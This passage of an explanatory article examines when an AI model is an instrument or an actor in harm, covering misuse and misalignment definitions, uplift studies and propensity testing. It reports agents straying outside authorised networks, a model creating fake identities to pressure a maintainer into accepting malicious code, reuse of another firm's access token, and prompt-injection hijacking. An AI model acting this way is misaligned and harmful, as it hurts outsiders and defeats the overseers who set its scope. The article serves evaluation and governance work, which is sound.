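# Treating an AI model as instrument or as actor when assigning responsibility for harm

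## What separates a model used for harm from a model that does harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) model that contributes to a harm is an *instrument* if it carries out or assists what a person chose to do, as when someone who wants to cause the harm uses the model to do it. The model is an *actor* if it selected the harmful goal itself, or selected a harmful way of reaching a harmless goal. The term "actor" means that the model made the choice and does not imply that it is conscious or to blame.

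Evaluators who test a model before release have to distinguish a model used for harm from a model that does harm. So do developers arguing that the model is safe enough, investigators examining an incident, and courts and legislators deciding who is liable. This was fairly easy when chatbots only answered questions, because a person had to carry out any harmful act. Companies now sell models that plan and act for hours, and the person who made the request may see none of the steps they take.

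### The parties and the terms

The *model* is the program that takes in text or images and produces output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, distinguishes the model from the *system*, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat window. Those components provide much of what makes harm possible. A *harness*, which the report calls "scaffolding", is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a place to run. An *agent* is a model whose harness lets it plan and act over many steps. Lawyers use "agent" in a different sense, for a person who acts on behalf of another.

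The *developer* trains the model, the *deployer* builds it into a product or service, and the *user* gives it a task. One company can fill all these roles. A bank that licenses a model for its help desk is a deployer, and its customers are the users. Definitions of "developer" vary. Bengio and colleagues include anyone who designs, builds or adapts AI, so the bank might be one too. Readers may therefore want to check which firm a writer means before agreeing that "the developer" is responsible.

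*Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm, or in the scale of that harm, from having the model rather than the next best tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a schematic formula for what a person can do with an AI's help, $C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$, where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person could do alone, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI can do, and $X$ is circumstances such as the task, the available tools and the restrictions on use. Calculating uplift also requires subtracting what the same person could have done with, say, a search engine, so a model that repeats a recipe from the first page of search results provides little uplift.

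*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally uses a model to cause. *Misalignment* is a model's pursuit of goals, or use of means, that its developer and user did not want. Bengio and colleagues instead define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. By their definition, a single bad act is evidence of misalignment but is not itself misalignment.

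Responsibility for harm can be causal, moral or legal. Causal responsibility means contributing to the harm, and a model can do that in the way a faulty brake or an icy road can. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which usually requires that someone knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Legal responsibility means being subject to punishment or made to pay under the law, and it can fall on a person who did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Calling a model an actor answers part of the causal question but doesn't settle who is to blame or who is legally liable.

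### Three questions and four cases

Most classifications depend on three questions: who set the goal, who chose the means, and who could have foreseen the harm and stopped it. The first two distinguish an instrument from an actor. The third identifies the people who may have to answer for the harm either way. The table applies all three to four invented cases.

| Case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the harmful means? | Who could have foreseen and stopped the harm? | The model's part |
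|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapon instructions.** A user asks a chatbot how to build a weapon, then builds it. | The user | The user | The user; behind the user, the developer, through refusals and filters | Instrument |
| **Ordered break-in.** A user tells an agent to break into a named firm. | The user | The user, who ordered a break-in; the agent picked the technique | The user; behind the user, the developer and deployer, through safeguards | Instrument |
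| **Money-making agent.** A user asks an agent to make money, and it breaks into other people's accounts. | The user, and the goal was harmless | The agent | The developer and deployer, if testing gave warning; the user, perhaps | Actor |
| **Hijacked agent.** An outsider hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends the outsider its user's files. | The outsider | Mostly the outsider | The outsider; also the deployer, who let the agent read both private files and strangers' web pages, and the developer | Instrument, in the outsider's hands |

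For the weapon instructions and the ordered break-in, the user is the answer to every question. The developer is also an answer to the question of foresight, but only as someone who might have prevented the harm. Neither case requires the model to go against its user's wishes, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that correct instruction-following cannot prevent harm when the instruction is harmful.

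It seems best to ask who chose the feature that made the act harmful. In the break-in, the user chose it by ordering a break-in at all, even though the agent chose which weakness to exploit and so, in one sense, chose the means. If the agent had wrecked a supplier's network on its way to the named firm, responsibility for that damage would have to be assigned separately, probably to the agent.

For the money-making agent, the three questions have different answers. The user set the goal, the agent chose the means, and the people best placed to foresee trouble may be at a company the user has never dealt with. Experts disagree about whether the agent has a goal of its own here. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant blamed the values that people put into a model and denied that the AI has any goals of its own. Another considered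 a system that pursues a subtask from a checklist it wrote itself, as part of a human project such as a database migration, and concluded that the subtask is "still an AI goal." The three questions avoid some of this disagreement, because the agent put the break-in on its checklist whether or not the break-in counts as a goal.

Hindsight remains a problem. The user will say afterwards that no theft was intended, and perhaps that is true, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people can describe almost any harmful consequence as "unintended" once it has happened. His remedy is to establish the relevant intention independently of the outcome. For an agent, that would mean going by the instructions, permissions and standing rules in force when it started. Foresight should also be judged independently of the outcome. Negligence law, as Großmann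 notes, judges conduct by what was knowable at the time, and what is knowable changes. OpenAI has disclosed that in July 2026 its own models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and got into another company's systems, so a developer whose agent does something similar now can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

The hijacked agent is an example of *prompt injection*, in which an outsider redirects an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. A person chose the harm, so the agent is an instrument, but it is the outsider's instrument rather than the user's. It also pursued a goal that neither the user nor the developer wanted, which fits the definition of misalignment well enough. The attack is well known in the industry, yet Großmann cites research in which classifiers meant to catch it did little better than chance when the attacker manipulated the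 context. A deployer can therefore foresee the harm without being able to filter it out reliably, though it can still limit what the agent can access.

### Definitions in use, and a quarrel over them

Published definitions address only some of these questions, which is part of why the harder cases are difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks mainly by who has bad intent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work.) In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that it needs maintenance. Structural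 risks arise among many people, organisations and systems, where no single change of behaviour would have prevented the harm.

By these definitions, the money-making agent is misaligned if it knew that its developer did not want it breaking into accounts, and mistaken if it did not. It is hard to establish what a model knew, though Shah and colleagues make this easier by counting even an "instinctive" bias picked up in training as knowledge. The hijacked agent fits none of the definitions neatly, since the person with bad intent is not the user and the agent may have taken the planted text for a genuine order. Shah and colleagues drew their categories according to which remedies apply, and they say that the categories overlap and leave gaps. They give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help copy it out of the company.

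In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts examines a simpler test, which classifies disasters by who wanted them. She describes the usual classification, in which a disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and an accident if those in power did not want it and it happened through error. She then applies the test to a businessman called Bob.

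In Grace's example, Bob can buy an AI system to plan his business strategy, and having it will determine whether he thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles while believing in climate change. Eventually the systems use all the resources in the universe to keep 21st-century businesses nominally successful. This outcome satisfies the AI's values, so it looks like misalignment. But Bob knowingly preferred it to the alternative, so it also looks like misuse. And leaving such a decision to Bob may have been a blunder by the technology's makers or by legislators, which would make it an accident. Grace concludes that outcomes result from the interaction of several parties' choices, and that cases like Bob's are a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy.

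The word "wanted" is the weak point, because Bob wanted a good business and only accepted the side effects he foresaw. Similarly, most people who drive don't want climate change, even if they know that driving contributes to it. The three questions work somewhat better because they can have different answers. Bob set a harmless goal, the systems chose the means, and Bob foresaw the result. He couldn't have stopped it, since one customer's refusal changes nothing, but the makers and the legislators could have.

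This gap between foreseeing a harm and being able to prevent it is close to what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had in mind in 2019 when they called for a "structural perspective" on risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They were concerned about harms such as the destabilising of nuclear deterrence, which are neither system failures nor anyone's malicious plan. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger later made a related point in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where he argues that most existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival) is structural in the way climate change is. He expects reckless deployment by people who should know better, and he objects that calling the result an "accident" absolves them by making it sound unforeseeable. He also thinks "misuse" wrongly suggests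 a villain bent on destruction, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are just selfish enough to trade some risk for a large personal gain. He asked others to stop drawing the distinction without caveats.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking Krueger how he would distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Byrnes said newcomers keep assuming he means the deliberate case, however often he tells them he means the other. Rohin Shah, who was later first author on the DeepMind paper, thought Krueger had the connotations backwards. Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still worried that talk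 of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push developers to be less careful.

Under Rob Bensinger's rule for mixed cases, if someone tries to become dictator using an AI and loses control of it, the result counts as an accident, because the person's intentions make no difference to what happens. That rule may be useful for planning research, but it would work badly in court, because the person still tried to become dictator.

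Krueger later clarified that he objects less to either term than to treating the two as a dichotomy. Byrnes agreed that the two don't cover every case, since a war with AGIs on both sides could wipe out humanity in the crossfire without either side having misused anything or lost control of its system. They still disagreed about whether such cases are central or marginal. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has proposed dropping the distinction. Krueger seems right that two categories are too few, especially for slow, economy-wide harms. For a single incident with an agent, however, it would be odd not to ask whether the people in charge wanted the outcome, since one can often find out from the orders they gave.

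### What turns on the answer

Evaluators run different tests depending on whether they treat a model as an instrument or an actor. To estimate the risk of misuse, they measure what the model can do for someone willing to cause harm. To look for misalignment, they give the model a goal and then add conflicting instructions, threats of shutdown or chances to evade oversight, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. CSIS finds that policymakers are more alert to misuse than to misalignment, which suggests that testing for misalignment will be thin if governments set the priorities.

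Labelling a harm as misuse or misalignment also determines what gets fixed, and a wrong label can leave the problem in place or make it worse. If a deployer treats the money-making agent as misuse, it bans the user, and the agent breaks into accounts for the next customer. If a developer treats the weapon instructions as misalignment and trains the model to follow its user's intentions more faithfully, the model becomes more helpful to the next weapon-builder. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues more generally that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although alignment need not do so in principle. Shah and colleagues accordingly keep two sets of remedies, restricting and monitoring access to stop bad users, and improving training and oversight to address misalignment, with further controls that treat the model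 as an untrusted insider.

The label can also affect whether an incident is disclosed. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. An incident that its staff classify as misuse may never enter that reporting process. OpenAI is careful about early labels in its guide to *Misalignment monitoring*, a service that can stop an agent mid-conversation. It warns there that a flag does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against instructions.

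The two cases also differ in whom the victims can hold liable for their losses. In the ordered break-in, the firm can sue the person who gave the order, if it can find him. When the money-making agent emptied people's accounts, the user meant no harm, the deployer followed the instructions, and the developer knew none of the people involved. Each can blame the others. If no person meets the conditions for being responsible, philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and the account holders bear the loss themselves unless the law assigns it to somebody anyway.

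## Measuring how much a model helps a human attacker

Evaluators measure how useful a model is as an instrument by running an *uplift study*. Some people attempt a task with the model, others attempt it without, and the evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. Because they can't stage a real attack, they use safer substitutes for the attacker, the tools and the attack, and the accuracy of the result depends on how closely these match the real ones.

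### Designing the study

Test designers start by choosing a threat, which includes both an attacker and a harm. A beginner trying to copy a known pathogen needs very different help from a well-funded team trying to create a new one. The threat largely determines who should take part. Novices are easier to recruit, but a novice who makes twice as much progress with the model may still be far from able to cause harm, whereas an expert may need only a little help. Experts are also scarce. In its review of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR complained that the human-run evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

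The designers then decide what the comparison group may use, which is usually web search. Keeping AI out of it now takes some effort. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had to block even the AI summaries that search engines show. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind chatbots.) But a real attacker who can't get help from one model can try an older model, or one whose weights anyone can download. If those would have helped nearly as much, a comparison with web search overstates how much the new model adds.

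Older models can serve as the comparison instead. Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with its models' help. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the results, participants using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Participants made fewer errors with Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6, so a gap of one error between models may be mostly noise.

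Volunteers can't build a weapon, so they do a substitute task. They might answer exam questions, write a plan, do permitted laboratory work that needs similar skills, or attack a network built for the purpose. Every substitute leaves something out. Writing a plan doesn't test manual skill, and a laboratory exercise that supplies the equipment doesn't test whether volunteers could obtain it.

Finally, a study can test a model with its safeguards off, to estimate what an attacker could get by defeating them or stealing the model, or with them on, to estimate what an ordinary customer could get. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. The difference between the two estimates may be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) kept safeguards on and found that 89.6% of the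 participants who had models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

### Absolute and relative uplift

Researchers can express the result in two ways:

$$\text{absolute uplift} = P(\text{success with model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

$$\text{relative uplift} = \frac{P(\text{success with model})}{P(\text{success without it})}$$

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. On average, the number of successful attacks rises from one a year to five. The relative uplift is a factor of five, and the absolute uplift is 0.4 percentage points, or four more successful attacks a year.

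Suppose people attempt 1,000 attacks a year, and a model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The chance is five times higher, but the model adds only one successful attack every 250 years. If the chance rises from 20% to 40%, it only doubles, but the model adds 200 successful attacks a year. A decision about release should therefore rest on the absolute increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the number of people likely to try and the harm each success would do. The number of people may also rise, since some who would not otherwise have bothered might try once they have a capable assistant.

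The absolute figure from a laboratory exercise doesn't show how often real attacks would succeed, because the exercise is much easier than an attack, or at least different. But analysts can take the ratio from the study and apply it to a separate estimate of how often real attackers succeed now. This assumes that the ratio carries over to real attacks, and forecasters doubt that it fully does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift in the laboratory with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is presumably because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several, and novices are only some of the people who might cause an outbreak.

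### Three controlled studies

Hong and colleagues tested novices in a real laboratory, while Zhang and colleagues tested them on computer-based biology problems. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The table gives both kinds of uplift, calculated from one main result in each study.

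| Study | Participants | What counted as success | With the model | Without it | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours per task | Correct answers | Just over 17% | About 5% | About 12 points | About 3.5 |
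| Yu and colleagues | 40 testers in 20 matched pairs, eight hours | Finding a weakness on an internal machine | 65% | 15% | 50 points | 4.3 |

The laboratory trial is the largest of its kind. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. There was good reason to expect a large effect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

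Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a model that cuts success by three-quarters about as well as one that multiplies it by two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These results are weak evidence that models helped modestly, and they shouldn't be read as evidence that models gave no help.

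It is also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, 60 people with models had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The review found that only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, a respectable rate for beginners. So part of what looked like poor lab technique was bad advice from the models. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

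The computer-based study gave a much clearer result. Novices with models did better on seven of eight sets of problems, and beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where that comparison was possible. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and is higher than the plain ratio of accuracy, about 3.5. The two studies don't contradict each other, since answering questions about laboratory work is a different skill from doing it.

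In the cybersecurity study, the assisted participants used the coding agent Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. They scored an average of 65.95 for the weaknesses they found, compared with 26.75 for the unassisted participants, and the assisted member scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. However, the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without a model. The 50-point uplift in the table is imprecise because each group had only 20 people. A rough 95% interval, ignoring the pairing, is about 24 to 76 points.

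### How developers turn results into thresholds

Developers use such results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model at the High level could strengthen the ways people can already cause severe harm, while a model at the Critical level could create ways that have never existed before.

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables "novice" actors to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with what tools available in 2021 could provide. This threshold treats the model as an instrument, because it presupposes a person who wants to do the harm and needs help.

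The choice of 2021 as the baseline is debatable, because it makes OpenAI count everything AI has added since then, including help that an attacker could now get free from a rival's model. A comparison with today's tools would show more accurately what withholding this one model would achieve. But if every developer compared its new model with last year's, many small improvements could together make a helpless attacker dangerous without any single release exceeding the threshold. The fixed date therefore seems better for deciding when safeguards are due, while a comparison with current tools seems better for deciding whether those safeguards will do any good by themselves.

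The wording doesn't set a number for how much assistance is "meaningful," so the developer has to judge. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed, and graders marked the plans against a rubric. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the uplift as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues name the uplift trials as one of the reasons Anthropic placed Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. The uplift figures are ratios between marks for written plans from very small groups, and nobody can convert them into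 a number of extra attacks.

Anthropic has since paid more attention to whether the plans would work. According to the notes *CB Threat Models*, expert graders assessing Claude Mythos Preview looked for a plan that the model had greatly improved and that could credibly be carried out, and no participant produced one. This test is closer to the absolute measure, because a model can make a terrible plan three times better without making it workable. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel weapon.

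OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks" for attackers. The Critical threshold instead concerns what the model can do on its own. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical model either finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention," or plans and carries out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal." A comparison group can't test for this, because the threshold doesn't depend on what a person could do alone. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 at High in July 2026 partly because it could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets in testing. In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. The wording of the thresholds may change, since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging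 Face breach* (2026).

### When the attacker's skill stops mattering

The worked example assumed that each attacker makes one attempt a year. A fuller version would be

$$\text{successful attacks per year} = N \times A \times p,$$

where $N$ is the number of operators, $A$ is the number of complete attempts each one makes, and $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Uplift studies measure the change in $p$. That was reasonable while every attempt used up days of a skilled person's time, because $A$ was small and a chatbot could not raise it much.

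An agent that carries out the whole attack changes this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an experienced criminal makes ten careful attempts a year and succeeds in 5% of them, or one success every two years. With an agent, the same criminal launches 5,000 attempts a year and succeeds in 0.2%, or ten successes a year. There are now 20 times as many victims, but researchers who gave each participant a single attempt would conclude that the agent had made the criminal's success rate 25 times lower.

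The comparison with an unaided person also loses its meaning. If the operator only gives the order, a novice and an expert with the same agent will succeed equally often. The measured uplift will be large for the novice and small for the expert, but only because the expert could do more without the agent. No unaided person can make 5,000 attempts, so for attacks on that scale the denominator of the ratio is zero.

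Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone scored 0.492 on one set of molecular biology questions, while novices using models scored 0.253. An attacker who realised that human involvement lowered the score could let the model answer alone, so a study of novices using models may understate the danger.

Yu and colleagues found that people still contributed something. When they ran the same agent by itself on the same network, it scored 76, more than the average assisted participant. But it never got into the internal network, whereas 13 of the 20 assisted participants did. This was one run with one model, chosen partly because it would do authorised testing without constant interruptions, and stronger models now exist. In 2025, an agent had already carried out most of an espionage campaign. Biology will probably change more slowly, because somebody has to do the laboratory work, but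 evaluators have begun to prepare for change there too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own.

### What to measure instead

*Attempts per operator*, the $A$ in the formula, is the most direct replacement. Evaluators can estimate it by having one person run as many simultaneous attacks on test networks as they can manage. In practice, the limit may come from the developer, which can ban accounts and look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI described its safeguards for GPT-5.6 as aimed at "making malicious use at scale harder," which amounts to limiting $A$ while accepting that some single attempts will get past them.

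*Cost per success* is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. If an attempt costs $20 and has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, each success costs $10,000 on average. An attacker who wants money will stop if the average victim yields less than that, and safeguards that double the cost of each attempt will raise that threshold to $20,000. The figure is less informative about attackers who want destruction and have a budget. It also tends to be too low in tests, where there may be no defenders to notice the first hundred failures and fix the vulnerability.

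*The number of human decisions needed* determines how many sessions one operator can supervise. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions by their 20 assisted participants, or about 57 in each eight-hour session. If each intervention took two minutes, a session would take nearly two hours of the operator's attention, and one operator working 2,000 hours a year could supervise about 1,000 sessions. If the agent needed only one such decision per session, the same operator could supervise 60,000. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes roughly that case with the phrase "given only a high level desired goal".

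A simple count of the person's decisions gives each one equal weight, even though some matter more than others. In 48% of the interventions the person specified what to do next, and in 17% the person authorised something the agent had proposed. Clicking "yes" fifty times may contribute almost nothing, yet it would count for far more than picking the next target once, which takes judgment. It would be better to count only the decisions that changed what the agent did, or to remove one kind of decision at a time and see whether the attack still works.

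This last measure bears on whether the model is still an instrument. As people make fewer of the decisions, the agent makes more of them, and some will be ones that nobody wanted. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 43% of the testers who mostly gave an agent a goal and let it plan the rest named straying outside the permitted boundaries as a frequent problem, against 6% to 26% of those who kept more control. (They could name only two problems, so part of the difference may come from other problems becoming rarer.)

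In the experiment, 15 of the 20 participants assisted by a model went outside the authorised part of the network at least once, compared with two of the 20 who worked without one. The agent running alone did so 73 times. In a real attack, those excursions would mean extra victims whom the attacker never chose. An uplift study that scores only the assigned task will not count these excursions.

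## Testing what harm a model does unasked

In the penetration-testing study by Yu and colleagues, the agent working alone left the permitted part of the network 73 times unasked. Evaluators who want to know whether a model will behave as an actor have to measure such conduct deliberately and separate it from harm that a tester ordered.

### Capability, compliance and propensity

An evaluator could run three kinds of test on the money-making agent, which broke into other people's accounts after its user asked it only to make money. In a *capability test*, the evaluator orders the model to break into a dummy account, usually with the model's safeguards off, and sees whether it can do so without help. In a *compliance test*, the evaluator gives the same order and counts how often the model obeys instead of refusing. In a *propensity test*, the evaluator asks the model only to make money, leaves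 the dummy account poorly protected, and counts how often the model breaks in unasked.

Capability and compliance tests treat the model as an instrument, because a person chooses the harm. Only a propensity test shows whether the model will choose harm unasked, and its results can differ from those of the other two. A model that can break into almost anything may never do so unasked. Another might refuse every order to steal but still steal to achieve some other goal.

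### An attack carried out to order

A striking capability result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on Zero Energy, the simulated network of an invented company. The designers of AISI's earlier networks planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy has none. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

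The models received a high-level goal and no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, AISI had reported that the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts.

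Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of the test. No security team was watching the network, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

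AISI's result is good evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating, which concerns what a model can do when given such a goal. But it is not evidence about the models' propensity to attack, because AISI told them to. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, but a person had chosen the attack, as in the ordered break-in. A model that would never attack a network without permission could also have scored 12 out of 12. The result also doesn't settle whether the models would comply in public use, since AISI switched off the cyber safeguards and OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter ones.

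### Overreach in a test that permits attacks

A capability test can produce evidence about propensity if the model does more than the tester asked, as happened at AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents therefore didn't need to break out of a sealed test environment, whereas OpenAI's models had done so in the Hugging Face intrusion that month.

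AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

To measure how often a model overreaches, it is better to count runs than actions, because one persistent agent can take many actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, with a rough 95% interval of 11% to 35%. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, or 3%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 15%. These intervals are too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left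 public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as overreach. When a tester orders an attack with safeguards off, the model is the tester's instrument for everything the order covers, so a break-in within that scope is not, by itself, evidence of overreach. Only conduct outside the stated scope can count as the model's own choice. The scope at AISI was incomplete. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it contained no rules for using the internet.

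That gap matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two actions that AISI counted because they involved real outside services and weren't necessary for the task. In the first, it reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, tried to get around account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the second, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, though the setup didn't work. A human tester with open internet access might well have registered those accounts without thinking it a violation. Using somebody else's token is harder to excuse. Deceiving a stranger into accepting malicious code is much worse, and nobody should need to prohibit it in a prompt.

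The task may also have encouraged the models to overreach. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding its scope, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage such behaviour. But the mistake explains only part of the result, because some agents overreached even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

A separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, shows how a badly stated boundary can make scoring unreliable. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In one exercise, the invented target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Judged by the stated scope, it attacked the target that the tester had named. The test's designers seem mostly responsible for the choice of the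 wrong site, although it would matter whether the model noticed the mistake and carried on.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic now asks testers to list permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to check beforehand that the task is solvable. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a misconfigured environment leaves a connection open, the statement that the model has no access is false, and a model that uses the connection has not disobeyed anyone. An instruction not to access the internet would still apply, so the tester could score a breach of it.

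### Building a test of propensity

After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested how often models would launch such an attack on an outsider (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They used a simulated internet so the models could not harm anyone. Their design includes the main parts of any propensity test.

The *legitimate goal* was a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target, which gave the model a reason to act without requiring the harm under study. The *harmful shortcut* was an attack on an unrelated person or project, such as an open-source software maintainer. To make the shortcut tempting, Järviniemi and colleagues started each run with a summary of earlier failed attempts, like the summaries agents write for themselves during long tasks.

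The *stated boundary* was the description of the target in scope. Without one, the evaluators could not tell whether a model had disobeyed or had reasonably interpreted a vague order. They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each model through all of them two to five times. They used these *repeated runs* because a model's behavior varies between attempts, and a single scenario might have a quirk that provokes or prevents an attack.

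The scoring rule divided an attack into five stages: investigating an outsider, developing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer, and trying to deliver malicious code. The first two have no effects outside the permitted scope, so counting them as harm would be misleading. The rate depends heavily on which stage is counted. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%.

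The table gives the results for delivery, together with the main reason that each model's chain of thought gave when it stopped short.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
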